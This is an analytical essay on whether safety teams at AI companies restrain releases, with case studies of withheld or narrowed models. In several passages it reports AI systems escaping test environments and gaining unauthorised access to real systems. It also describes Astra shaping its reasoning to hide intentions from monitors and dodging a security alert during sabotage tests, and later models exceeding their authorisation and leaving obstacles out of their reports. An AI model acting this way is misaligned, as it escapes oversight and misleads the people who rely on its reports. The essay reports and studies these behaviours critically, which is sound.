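Shah's advice on persuasion follows from his account of how models get built. He suggests treating companies as "apathetic" instead of hostile. They care about safety, but everyone is busy, so a proposal should spell out exactly what to do and why it will not harm the other things the company wants from the model. This approach works for measures that barely affect the company's other goals, but it helps less with a proposal to delay the launch by two months.

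Debate within Shah's own team seems to be open. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that any member can raise an objection and the others will listen. They also report significant support from Google DeepMind's leadership, and say they "prefer knowledge over advocacy", by which they mean that their job is mainly to settle factual disputes and improve methods. For example, they studied when training a model on its written reasoning is risky, where others might have built a demonstration that it is bad. Such evidence may convince a sceptical executive better than a campaign would, but it restrains the company only where the disagreement is about facts. Persuading an executive who agrees about the risk but wants to launch anyway takes a different sort of argument.

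*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023, substantially updated in 2024) suggests that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience". It advises employees to save criticism for the most important issues, and says criticism carries more weight from someone who does the job very well. It also warns that people who argue badly may convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak. 80,000 Hours thinks speaking up will often make no difference, and says the hope of influencing a company's decisions probably shouldn't be a major reason to join it.

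Evidence that safety staff had persuaded their employer would be a recorded objection followed by a changed decision. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites something close to this at OpenAI, where current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, in public and in private, and obtained clarifications and commitments. Those employees were not necessarily safety staff, and a promise about political activity is a much smaller concession for a company than delaying a model.

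Earlier research found that ethics staff at technology companies had difficulty persuading others. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose task was to bring ethics into product development. The paper calls these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they were trying to establish new practices inside their organisations. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Ethics was hard to express in the metrics their employers used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. Raising a problem was therefore personally risky, particularly for people from marginalised backgrounds.

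The study predates published safety frameworks, and today's alignment teams have some advantages over the workers it describes. These teams can measure how often a model deceives its users, and a framework may require someone to read the results. They still face launch schedules and reorganisations, and a team that depends on goodwill has to rebuild it whenever the people it knows leave or change roles.

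### Threatening to leave

AI developers compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. Karnofsky says many of Anthropic's best people work there because they want the company to give up some competitive advantage for safety. Their talent helps Anthropic keep up with its competitors while putting effort into safety, and that effort helps attract more people like them. If Anthropic became reckless, it would risk losing them. Competitors that want to hire the same people also have a reason to take safety more seriously.

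The best-known use of this power had little to do with caution. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive. The threat worked because much of the workforce joined it and because, as 80,000 Hours recounts, Altman appeared willing to take them to Microsoft. A safety team is a small part of the staff, so its threat is much weaker unless engineers elsewhere in the company would leave too. Karnofsky has also noticed that when a company's safety people leave, it moves researchers from other work into their jobs. That keeps some safety work going, but it also means that losing the people who objected does less damage to the company.

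The influence safety staff have because they might resign is the hardest kind to observe. An executive who expects resignations may drop a plan before anyone threatens to leave, and nobody outside the company would know. A public resignation usually means the threat failed, so counting departures would understate how often the possibility of resignation has changed a decision. Records showing that executives discussed whom they might lose before they made a decision would be better evidence.

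### Whether cautious people should take these jobs

If staff can restrain a developer, people who fear AI have a reason to work for one. 80,000 Hours thinks some safety roles at these companies are among the most valuable jobs available, mainly because they give staff better models, more computing power and closer contact with the people who build the systems. It also warns that most other jobs there mainly speed up the development of dangerous technology. It rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, arguing that the company presumably hired the person it expected to do it best.

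In his defence, Karnofsky argues that too many of the competing companies don't want to slow down. He disagrees with the many people who think that every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. If everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he would expect only a slight slowdown, and he thinks the remaining companies would be glad to have less competition.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes making a similar decision with more misgivings. He is a philosopher who spent years studying AI risk at a grant-making organisation before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He believes AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company should be allowed to impose such a risk. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can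 do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as study frontier models and share evidence of danger.

In a footnote, Carlsmith says he is wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic doing such things when they would significantly hurt its commercial success. That limits the argument considerably, since restraint would matter most in those cases. He can imagine a time when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

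Karnofsky suggests that eight or nine in ten safety-minded people should join the most responsible company, where they will do their best work and reward good behaviour, and that the rest should join the others. His impression is that people who chose a company that needed them more have tended to come away disappointed. Shlegeris thinks an additional person does much less for the adoption of safety measures at Anthropic than elsewhere, because Anthropic already has many people who will try to introduce them. If staff do restrain their employers, Karnofsky's split puts most of them where restraint is least needed. He answers that sending the best people to the worst companies would remove the recruiting advantage that rewards a responsible one.

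### Selection, changing views and equity

Even if a company never overrules its safety staff, internal restraint can weaken if employees who criticize the company leave or are never hired. Shlegeris says most of the former employees he has talked to left because the work was unpleasant. One commenter on his essay feared that companies would learn to avoid applicants who worry about misalignment because they cause trouble. 80,000 Hours notes that the employees who remain are selected for their belief in the company's decisions. It has also heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other roles.

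Farquhar and Shah's team at Google DeepMind looks for people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, so at least one large developer deliberately hires people with these worries. But Farquhar and Shah also say they described their approach, including its preference for knowledge over advocacy, mainly to attract candidates who like it, so a worried person who wants to campaign inside the company may not apply.

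Those who do join may gradually adopt their employer's outlook. Carlsmith accepts that people absorb the views around them. He published his main beliefs before he started and intends to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic, but he won't promise that his views will never move closer to his colleagues', because some of their arguments may be right. If his views do change, readers may not be able to tell whether a good argument or social pressure was responsible, but they can at least compare what he says later with his earlier writing. He needs Anthropic's approval to write publicly about his own work there, and can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself.

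Equity creates a more direct conflict. Employees at these companies receive much of their pay in shares, so one who argues successfully against a profitable release makes their own shares worth less. In 2025 Wiblin estimated that Karnofsky and his family had a stake worth tens, possibly hundreds, of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and said he had never cared much about money, but told listeners not to take his word for it. Carlsmith also decided to accept equity for now, citing what he could donate and his own security and freedom, and said he might give it up later.

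An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith said they had argued internally for commercially costly measures and could not recall thinking about their shares while doing so. Another commenter answered that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee thought friends, status and a secure job distorted judgement more than equity did. That may be true, but it is a further reason to doubt employees' judgement. Some employees have pledged shares to charity, which removes the personal gain, but a donor still wants the shares to be valuable.

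Companies could pay safety staff entirely in cash. Carlsmith points out that if this meant paying them less than other researchers, safety jobs would be less attractive to people who care about both safety and money. Equity may also help safety staff in internal arguments, since colleagues may listen more readily to someone who stands to lose as much as they do.

A stock market listing would change the conflict without removing it. Employees could sell their shares after any lock-up period and would then have less to lose from a delayed model. Those who kept their shares could see within hours how much news of a delay had cost them.

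## The view that safety teams protect reputation and ease release

A safety team may also raise the value of the company's shares. Investors will pay more for a stake in a company they trust, and legislators who trust it may leave it alone, whether or not the team delays any releases. Some sceptics say the team is for show and changes nothing about the models. Others accept that the team does real work but think its main effect is to make the company more credible, which helps it recruit, raise money and avoid regulation. Still others argue that better safeguards let a company release models it would otherwise have held back, so overall risk may not fall.

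Critics often make these charges together, but each implies a different outcome if a company secretly dissolved its safety team. If the team had been for show, the models and launch dates would stay the same. If it had done real work that lent the company credibility, the models would get worse, but hiring and fundraising would continue until the news leaked. If its safeguards had been easing releases, the company would have to hold back some launches even though its reputation was intact. The charges can also contradict each other, because a team can't have been irrelevant to a launch that its safeguards made possible.

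### A team for show

Greenwashing is when companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the title as a matching word for when people misleadingly present themselves or their projects as more helpful to AI alignment than they are. Scholl's model case is a two-acre butterfly preserve in California, on which the oil company Chevron reportedly spends little while spending many millions on television advertisements about it.

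Scholl also thinks greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment slightly, and some hoteliers post them sincerely. By the same reasoning, a safety team that occasionally fixes a model could still be safetywashing if the company claims the team does much more.

*Beware safety washing*, a post from January 2023, lists several ways to safety-wash, including starting or expanding a safety team and featuring it in the media without giving it much power. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he presumably did not think every such team was for show. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that safety washing is harder to prove than greenwashing.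 Anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but experts disagree about which approach to AI safety is right, and people could use the term to attack those who favour a different one.

A company can also end up with a team for show without anyone intending to deceive. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to work out what discrimination meant and how to measure compliance, according to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. In her later book, *Working Law* (2016), Edelman asks why discrimination persists although virtually all companies have policies against it. She answers that managers decide what a vague law means in daily practice. They create visible structures, such as policies and complaint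 procedures, and courts gradually come to accept these structures as compliance. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, writing about Edelman's book, identifies three conditions that favour such symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and professionals who interpret the law for the company.

AI safety rules come close to meeting these conditions. California's Senate Bill 53 lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds, and outsiders have no agreed measure of how safe a model is. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, consists largely of visible structures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that each company promises internal controls, an internal team to make sure they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord sets no penalties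 and does not require companies to publish audit results.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec found little evidence that corporate compliance programmes deter misconduct, and argued that they may largely serve a "window-dressing function". American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" programme. Companies can easily imitate the signs of an effective programme, and courts struggle to tell afterwards whether it worked. A company can therefore continue profitable misconduct and face a smaller penalty. Krawiec also thought most managers sincerely wanted to prevent violations.

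Her argument applies better to safety frameworks and committees than to alignment testing. A compliance programme has to change how employees behave, which is hard to observe, whereas an alignment team can measure how often a product deceives users. But outsiders rarely see those measurements in full, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that they often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework.

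Defenders reply that companies publish findings that embarrass them. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A team kept only for publicity would have little reason to look for such incidents.

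Some sceptics see even these warnings as advertising, because a model that can break into other companies' systems sounds powerful. The reply to them is therefore stronger when a company reports behaviour that no customer wants, such as its model cheating on tasks or lying about its work.

### Real work that lends credibility

In November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology executives in signing the MisAnthropic Statement. The Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the company's safety branding with a "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI", meaning AI that helps build its own successors. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation to win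 over investors, employees and the public while quietly retreating from earlier commitments. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the offering, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Investors were buying a leading AI business as well as a reputation for care, and nobody has separated the effects of the two on demand for the shares. The statement came out only a day before trading began, too late for the offering to show whether such criticism deters investors.

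There is better evidence that concern for safety helps Anthropic recruit, and it comes from the company's defenders. Karnofsky, for example, counts the talent this concern attracts as a reason for Anthropic to behave well. Critics of Anthropic's founders on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk, see this recruiting as the problem. They describe a pattern that began with DeepMind and continued with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which founders voice fears about AI, attract engineers and early investors who share those fears, and then compete to build more powerful models with money from large technology companies.

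Whether this recruiting advantage is harmful depends partly on how much more careful the company is than its competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models the effects of subsidising one of several AI developers. In the model, a subsidy often improves safety if the developer is much more safety-conscious than the others, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more so. If a good reputation works like a subsidy, the case for supporting Anthropic depends on a large gap between it and its competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ in July 2026, the highest of any company it graded, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. That is a small gap, though the grades rely largely on what companies publish.

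Critics have shown more about what regulation AI companies want than about whether safety teams help them get it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says Anthropic "markets themselves as the good guys" but quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would make it very hard to stop a dangerous company. The Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order to stop would expire after 45 days, and states could not require companies to publish safety plans. Anthropic has told reporters that it has called for regulation for several years. Both claims can be true if Anthropic wants regulation that leaves it free to proceed. Neither claim shows that legislators treat Anthropic more leniently because it employs alignment researchers.

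Defenders often reply to a cruder version of the charge, in which executives invent the danger to sell their product. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that AI researchers with no tie to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't answer the more careful charge, because sincere people can also benefit from a good reputation.

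A better reply is that some safety measures demand a lot from companies, but this doesn't settle the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that when the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from talking about danger, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the training pause the company had made a few weeks earlier. The pause was real and used scarce time, but the same measure could both reduce risk and improve the company's image.

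Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon looks more like a loss. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* cites it as a case of a cautious company forgoing revenue. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products. A sceptic could still say that the stand impressed other customers and recruits. Costs count against the credibility charge only when they exceed what the company could plausibly gain in reputation, and nobody has quantified that gain.

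A reputation for caution can also restrain a company, because disillusioned staff may leave or speak out, and a company that has promised to be careful is more vulnerable to their criticism. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

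But the restraint has limits. Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause unilaterally, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed commitments to pause. Customers and investors did not abandon these companies. A reputation seems to make breaking a promise embarrassing, which may be enough to prevent small breaches but not breaches that would be very profitable.

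### Safeguards that speed up release

The remaining argument assumes that the safety team is competent and honest. When a system becomes safer, its users may take more risks with it, an effect known as risk compensation. For example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. An AI developer with better filters may similarly release a more capable model, or release it to more people. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests this may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that taught chatbots to follow instructions and refuse some requests. By making models more reliable, the method may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

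Here the safeguard makes the model safer, and the firm then takes on more risk, which offsets the improvement. In the earlier numerical case, a clean test result led a firm to release, but the review changed only what the firm knew.

*Notes on risk compensation* uses a simple model to show how fully a developer could offset safety work by building more capable AI. Outsiders do an amount of safety work *S*, and a developer then chooses a level of capability *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and a safe outcome is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The developer's expected payoff is therefore exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*), which is highest at *C* = *S* − *k*. Once *S* exceeds *k*, the developer responds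 to each further unit of safety work by adding a unit of capability.

If the developer has nothing to lose (*k* = 0), the chance of avoiding catastrophe is always about 37%, however much safety work people do. If *k* is 1, more safety work lowers the chance. With safety, *S*, at 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance is 61%. When *S* doubles to 4, the developer raises capability to 3, and the chance falls to 47%. It would have risen to 78% if capability had stayed at 1. The chance falls because a developer with something to lose is very careful while safety is poor and becomes less careful as it improves.

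The result depends on the developer already holding back a great deal. A commenter objected that AI companies were not doing so, so they had no restraint to relax and safety work simply helped. The post's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but expected more as the systems grew more dangerous. The commenter also noted that much safety work reveals danger instead of reducing it, which helps developers agree on the size of the risk. By that reasoning, the criticism applies less to an alignment team's tests than to the filters its colleagues build.

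Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model with several competing companies. In it, competition can eliminate the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because each company uses the breakthrough to push performance further. But if companies are already near the highest practical performance, safety improvements always reduce risk. So safety research may help most at reckless companies, and small improvements may help least at fairly cautious ones. Safety improvements can also increase net risk in the model, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

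*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "dangerous valley problem". It suggests remedies including licensing, under which regulators could block deployments that pose more risk than society will accept.

In Gan's model from November 2026, developers respond to more productive safety research by speeding up capability research, which offsets part of the benefit. Three competing developers initially devote half their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers kept the same speed, the chance would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research to 61% of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster capability research cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario,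 so the figures are not forecasts. The direction is still informative, since even developers that race hard keep most of the benefit in the model.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms face no risk of disaster while their capabilities stay at or below a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. The faster the threshold rises, the less growth the firms give up by staying within it, so faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. When they show restraint, the firms still use safety progress to increase their capabilities, but without added risk. However, racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance their capabilities.

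These models concern the pace of development more than the release of a particular AI model, and none of them includes an alignment team inside a company. They do show that a company can become less cautious because its safety staff did good work, so faster launches are poor evidence that the staff have failed. A better test is whether their work reduced the risk from each launch by more than the company's reduced caution added.

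### Observations that would count against the view

A large safety team, a long system card or a new board committee would be weak evidence against this view, because a company could produce all of them for show. If dated internal findings supported the claim that the team made releases more cautious, they would also count against the charge that the team is for show. They would not settle whether the company also gained credibility.

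Restraint would have to lose the company money and be kept secret to count against the credibility charge. A company that limited its own use of a model for months, lost revenue as a result and never told anyone could not have been trying to improve its reputation. Outsiders might learn of such a case through a lawsuit, a leak or a regulator's demand for documents. Support for a law that let someone else stop the company's own releases would also be evidence against the charge, particularly if the company had something to lose from the law soon.

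The argument that safety teams ease release would look weak if a company's safeguards improved markedly but its launches became no faster, broader or more ambitious. It would also look weak if serious incidents became rarer as models grew more capable and more widely used. Developers already record when each safeguard was ready and when they scheduled each launch, so they could test this themselves. Outsiders mostly cannot, and it took lawsuits to make tobacco companies' comparable internal records public.

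## Releases that were held back or narrowed

Outsiders have to judge safety teams mostly by decisions that companies announced or reporters uncovered. In five recent cases, OpenAI or Anthropic withheld a model or feature, limited who could use it, or delayed training. Safety staff had usually found or said something beforehand that could explain the decision. But the companies were also dealing with security breaches, politicians and competitors, so the staff may have been right without affecting the decisions.

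If a company withholds the particular ability that testers found dangerous, the tests probably influenced the decision. A general pause is weaker evidence, because almost any pause would serve a company that only wants to look careful.

The practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers at the time accused OpenAI of holding the model back for publicity.

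### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, although no company rule required this. Executives may have been persuaded by the test results, or may have had other reasons to keep the model from the public.

Anthropic had other plausible reasons to restrict the release. Large models are expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might start with a few customers anyway. Anthropic's lawyers would have worried about a customer using the model to break into a bank. The restriction may also have been good publicity.

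Anthropic chose partners that could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers did, as one would expect if the test results drove the decision. A shortage of computing power or a wish for publicity is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic could have dealt with a shortage by raising the price or capping use, and any exclusive list of customers would have impressed the public. Legal caution could have led to the same choice, but the lawyers would first have had to learn from testers what the model could do.

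Most of the credit therefore goes to the staff who test for hacking ability. The alignment team's 24-hour review did not prevent the internal launch. Other companies may have reached the same policy independently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first. Because two companies with different safety teams adopted the same practice, the danger of cyberattacks may have mattered more than how persuasive either team was.

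### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI documented its decisions about GPT-6 Astra more fully, but it made them just after the Hugging Face incident in July, a breach that would have made almost any company more careful. The breach began during a hacking test and did not involve Astra. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which runs could resume.

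A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

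In further tests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In a test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it found and used two others that nobody had reported.

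OpenAI paused different activities at different times and for different reasons:

| When | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face breach |
| Two weeks after the breach | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some Astra training | Mainly the breach |
| From 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Possible Critical rating |
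| Until 28 August | Held back its largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Higher standards for the training environment |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers | Safeguards now sufficient |

#### The breach or the finding

The two-week pause, which attracted the most attention, is weak evidence of how much influence safety staff had. In its August announcement, OpenAI linked the pause to both the breach and the evidence about Astra. In *Path to Astra*, it wrote that it had paused the training after the breach to harden its infrastructure. Another company's systems had been broken into by then, and OpenAI's security engineers and lawyers would have had strong reason to demand a pause even without an alignment team.

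The hack also exposed a gap in the safety staff's monitoring, which focused on the uses OpenAI considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and detected this only after the hack. In that respect, internal monitoring should have prompted the pause before the hack did.

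The restrictions of 7 August are easier to credit to the testers. They came less than a day after the finding and applied to the same model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the Preparedness Framework also required a slowdown. Without the testers, however, OpenAI would not have known that the rule applied. The events match how defenders of written thresholds expect them to work. Staff had defined the danger level in advance, testers found that a model might have reached it, and the company acted before it was certain.

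The breach may still have made OpenAI quicker to apply the rule. A month earlier, executives might have asked for another round of tests before accepting that "cannot rule out" was enough. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, so no earlier case shows how it would have acted without a breach.

#### How much the release changed

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* points out that OpenAI had set no launch date, so there is no original schedule to compare with. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, and OpenAI later wrote that it had delayed parts of both development and release. The finding of 6 August can account for at most four weeks of delay, and OpenAI would have spent some of that time preparing the launch anyway. The eventual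 release of Astra does not seem to have been in doubt, since Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI said it would still release the model.

The terms of the release changed more clearly. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and it planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking. On tests that used known tricks for getting around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and warned them that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work. These measures used computing power and annoyed paying users, and they fit the finding closely.

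An article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) reported that members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which gave OpenAI a reason to show that it could stop voluntarily. But competition gave OpenAI a strong reason to keep the pause short. Its president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic had just released Fable 5.1 and was preparing to list its shares. Alberto Romero, in *GPT-6 Astra*, thought Astra's launch had seriously damaged the story Anthropic was telling investors.

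OpenAI's limits on hacking abilities after release made the product less useful to some customers just as the company was trying to win them from Anthropic. A sceptic could argue that the two-week training pause was about as long as OpenAI could wait and long enough to satisfy Washington, which might explain the pause's length but not these limits.

#### The fall in monitorability

OpenAI's staff reported a second problem with Astra that did not hold up the release. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well such monitors can detect misbehaviour, is substantially lower than that of earlier models.

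Astra often wrote shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs, and it had much more control over what it wrote than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In one test, researchers gave models a problem and an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-5.5 followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, whereas Astra did so 60.9% of the time. When researchers told Astra not to think about a trivia question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

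A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning can also hide its intentions there. When researchers told Astra to carry out secret sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems, it sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team. A stricter monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. Astra failed to hide reasoning that it needed for a difficult task, which limits what it could do undetected.

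OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests suggested it was less likely to misbehave. In one, researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol.

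This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on good behaviour in tests to make up for losing the means to check behaviour outside them. OpenAI promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it doesn't say where the limit is. The trade publication Forkast reported that two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, said publicly that they were deeply concerned about the decline.

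When testers thought Astra might have crossed the Preparedness Framework's threshold for hacking ability, OpenAI paused work the next day. When researchers reported a decline in the model's monitorability, for which the framework has no threshold, OpenAI disclosed it, added monitoring and went ahead. The hacking risk may simply have been more urgent, but the difference is also what one would expect if alignment staff have less influence when no written rule supports them.

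### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short in staying within scope and authorisation, and in how it told users about the work it had done. An assistant with these faults might use an account without permission, or give users a wrong idea of what it had finished.

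Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding laziness, meaning a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI had a more persistent product it could have sold. OpenAI chose not to sell it because of faults that alignment teams are meant to find.

In the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. Neither that report nor CBS News names the person who made the decision. The chief executive or a designee had the formal authority to make it, but a safety team could also have withdrawn its support before the question reached them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said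 outsiders need a way to determine how companies make such choices.

#### Reasons other than the tests

OpenAI was under great pressure that week. It had just disclosed that its agents had accessed Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it apologised to Australia for its handling of an earlier incident on government websites. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute published a study the same day, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations at significantly higher rates than its predecessors. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

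That week was a terrible time to release another model that exceeded its instructions. In terms of the earlier numerical example, the pressure made executives expect a flaw to do more damage, and the tests showed that this model had one. Perhaps neither the pressure nor the test results would have been enough alone.

The test results seem to have led OpenAI to withhold this particular model, since pressure on the company as a whole does not explain why it stopped one model and apparently carried on with others. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to look cautious, it could have slowed all its launches. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, a spokesperson said on the day of the cancellation that more models would follow soon. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists safety documentation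 for GPT-6.1 Terra, which has the same version number as the withheld model.

A desire for publicity could explain the decision, but not very convincingly. A newspaper broke the news the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would normally want attention on what it is launching, although someone at OpenAI may have leaked the story deliberately. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, since customers already had the 25-day-old GPT-6 Astra and missed only an improvement to it. The model's faults might also have driven away customers, so a product manager with no interest in alignment could have wanted to fix them.

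#### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If OpenAI was applying a fixed standard when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the new model should have done clearly better on the two problems OpenAI had cited. The evidence is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which rates GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller related model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and poor reporting was one of the two problems cited in September.

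GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when researchers were testing it. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and strengthening containment for internal training and evaluation. After finding that the new models were easier to trick into harmful answers, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. It also planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small group it had approved separately.

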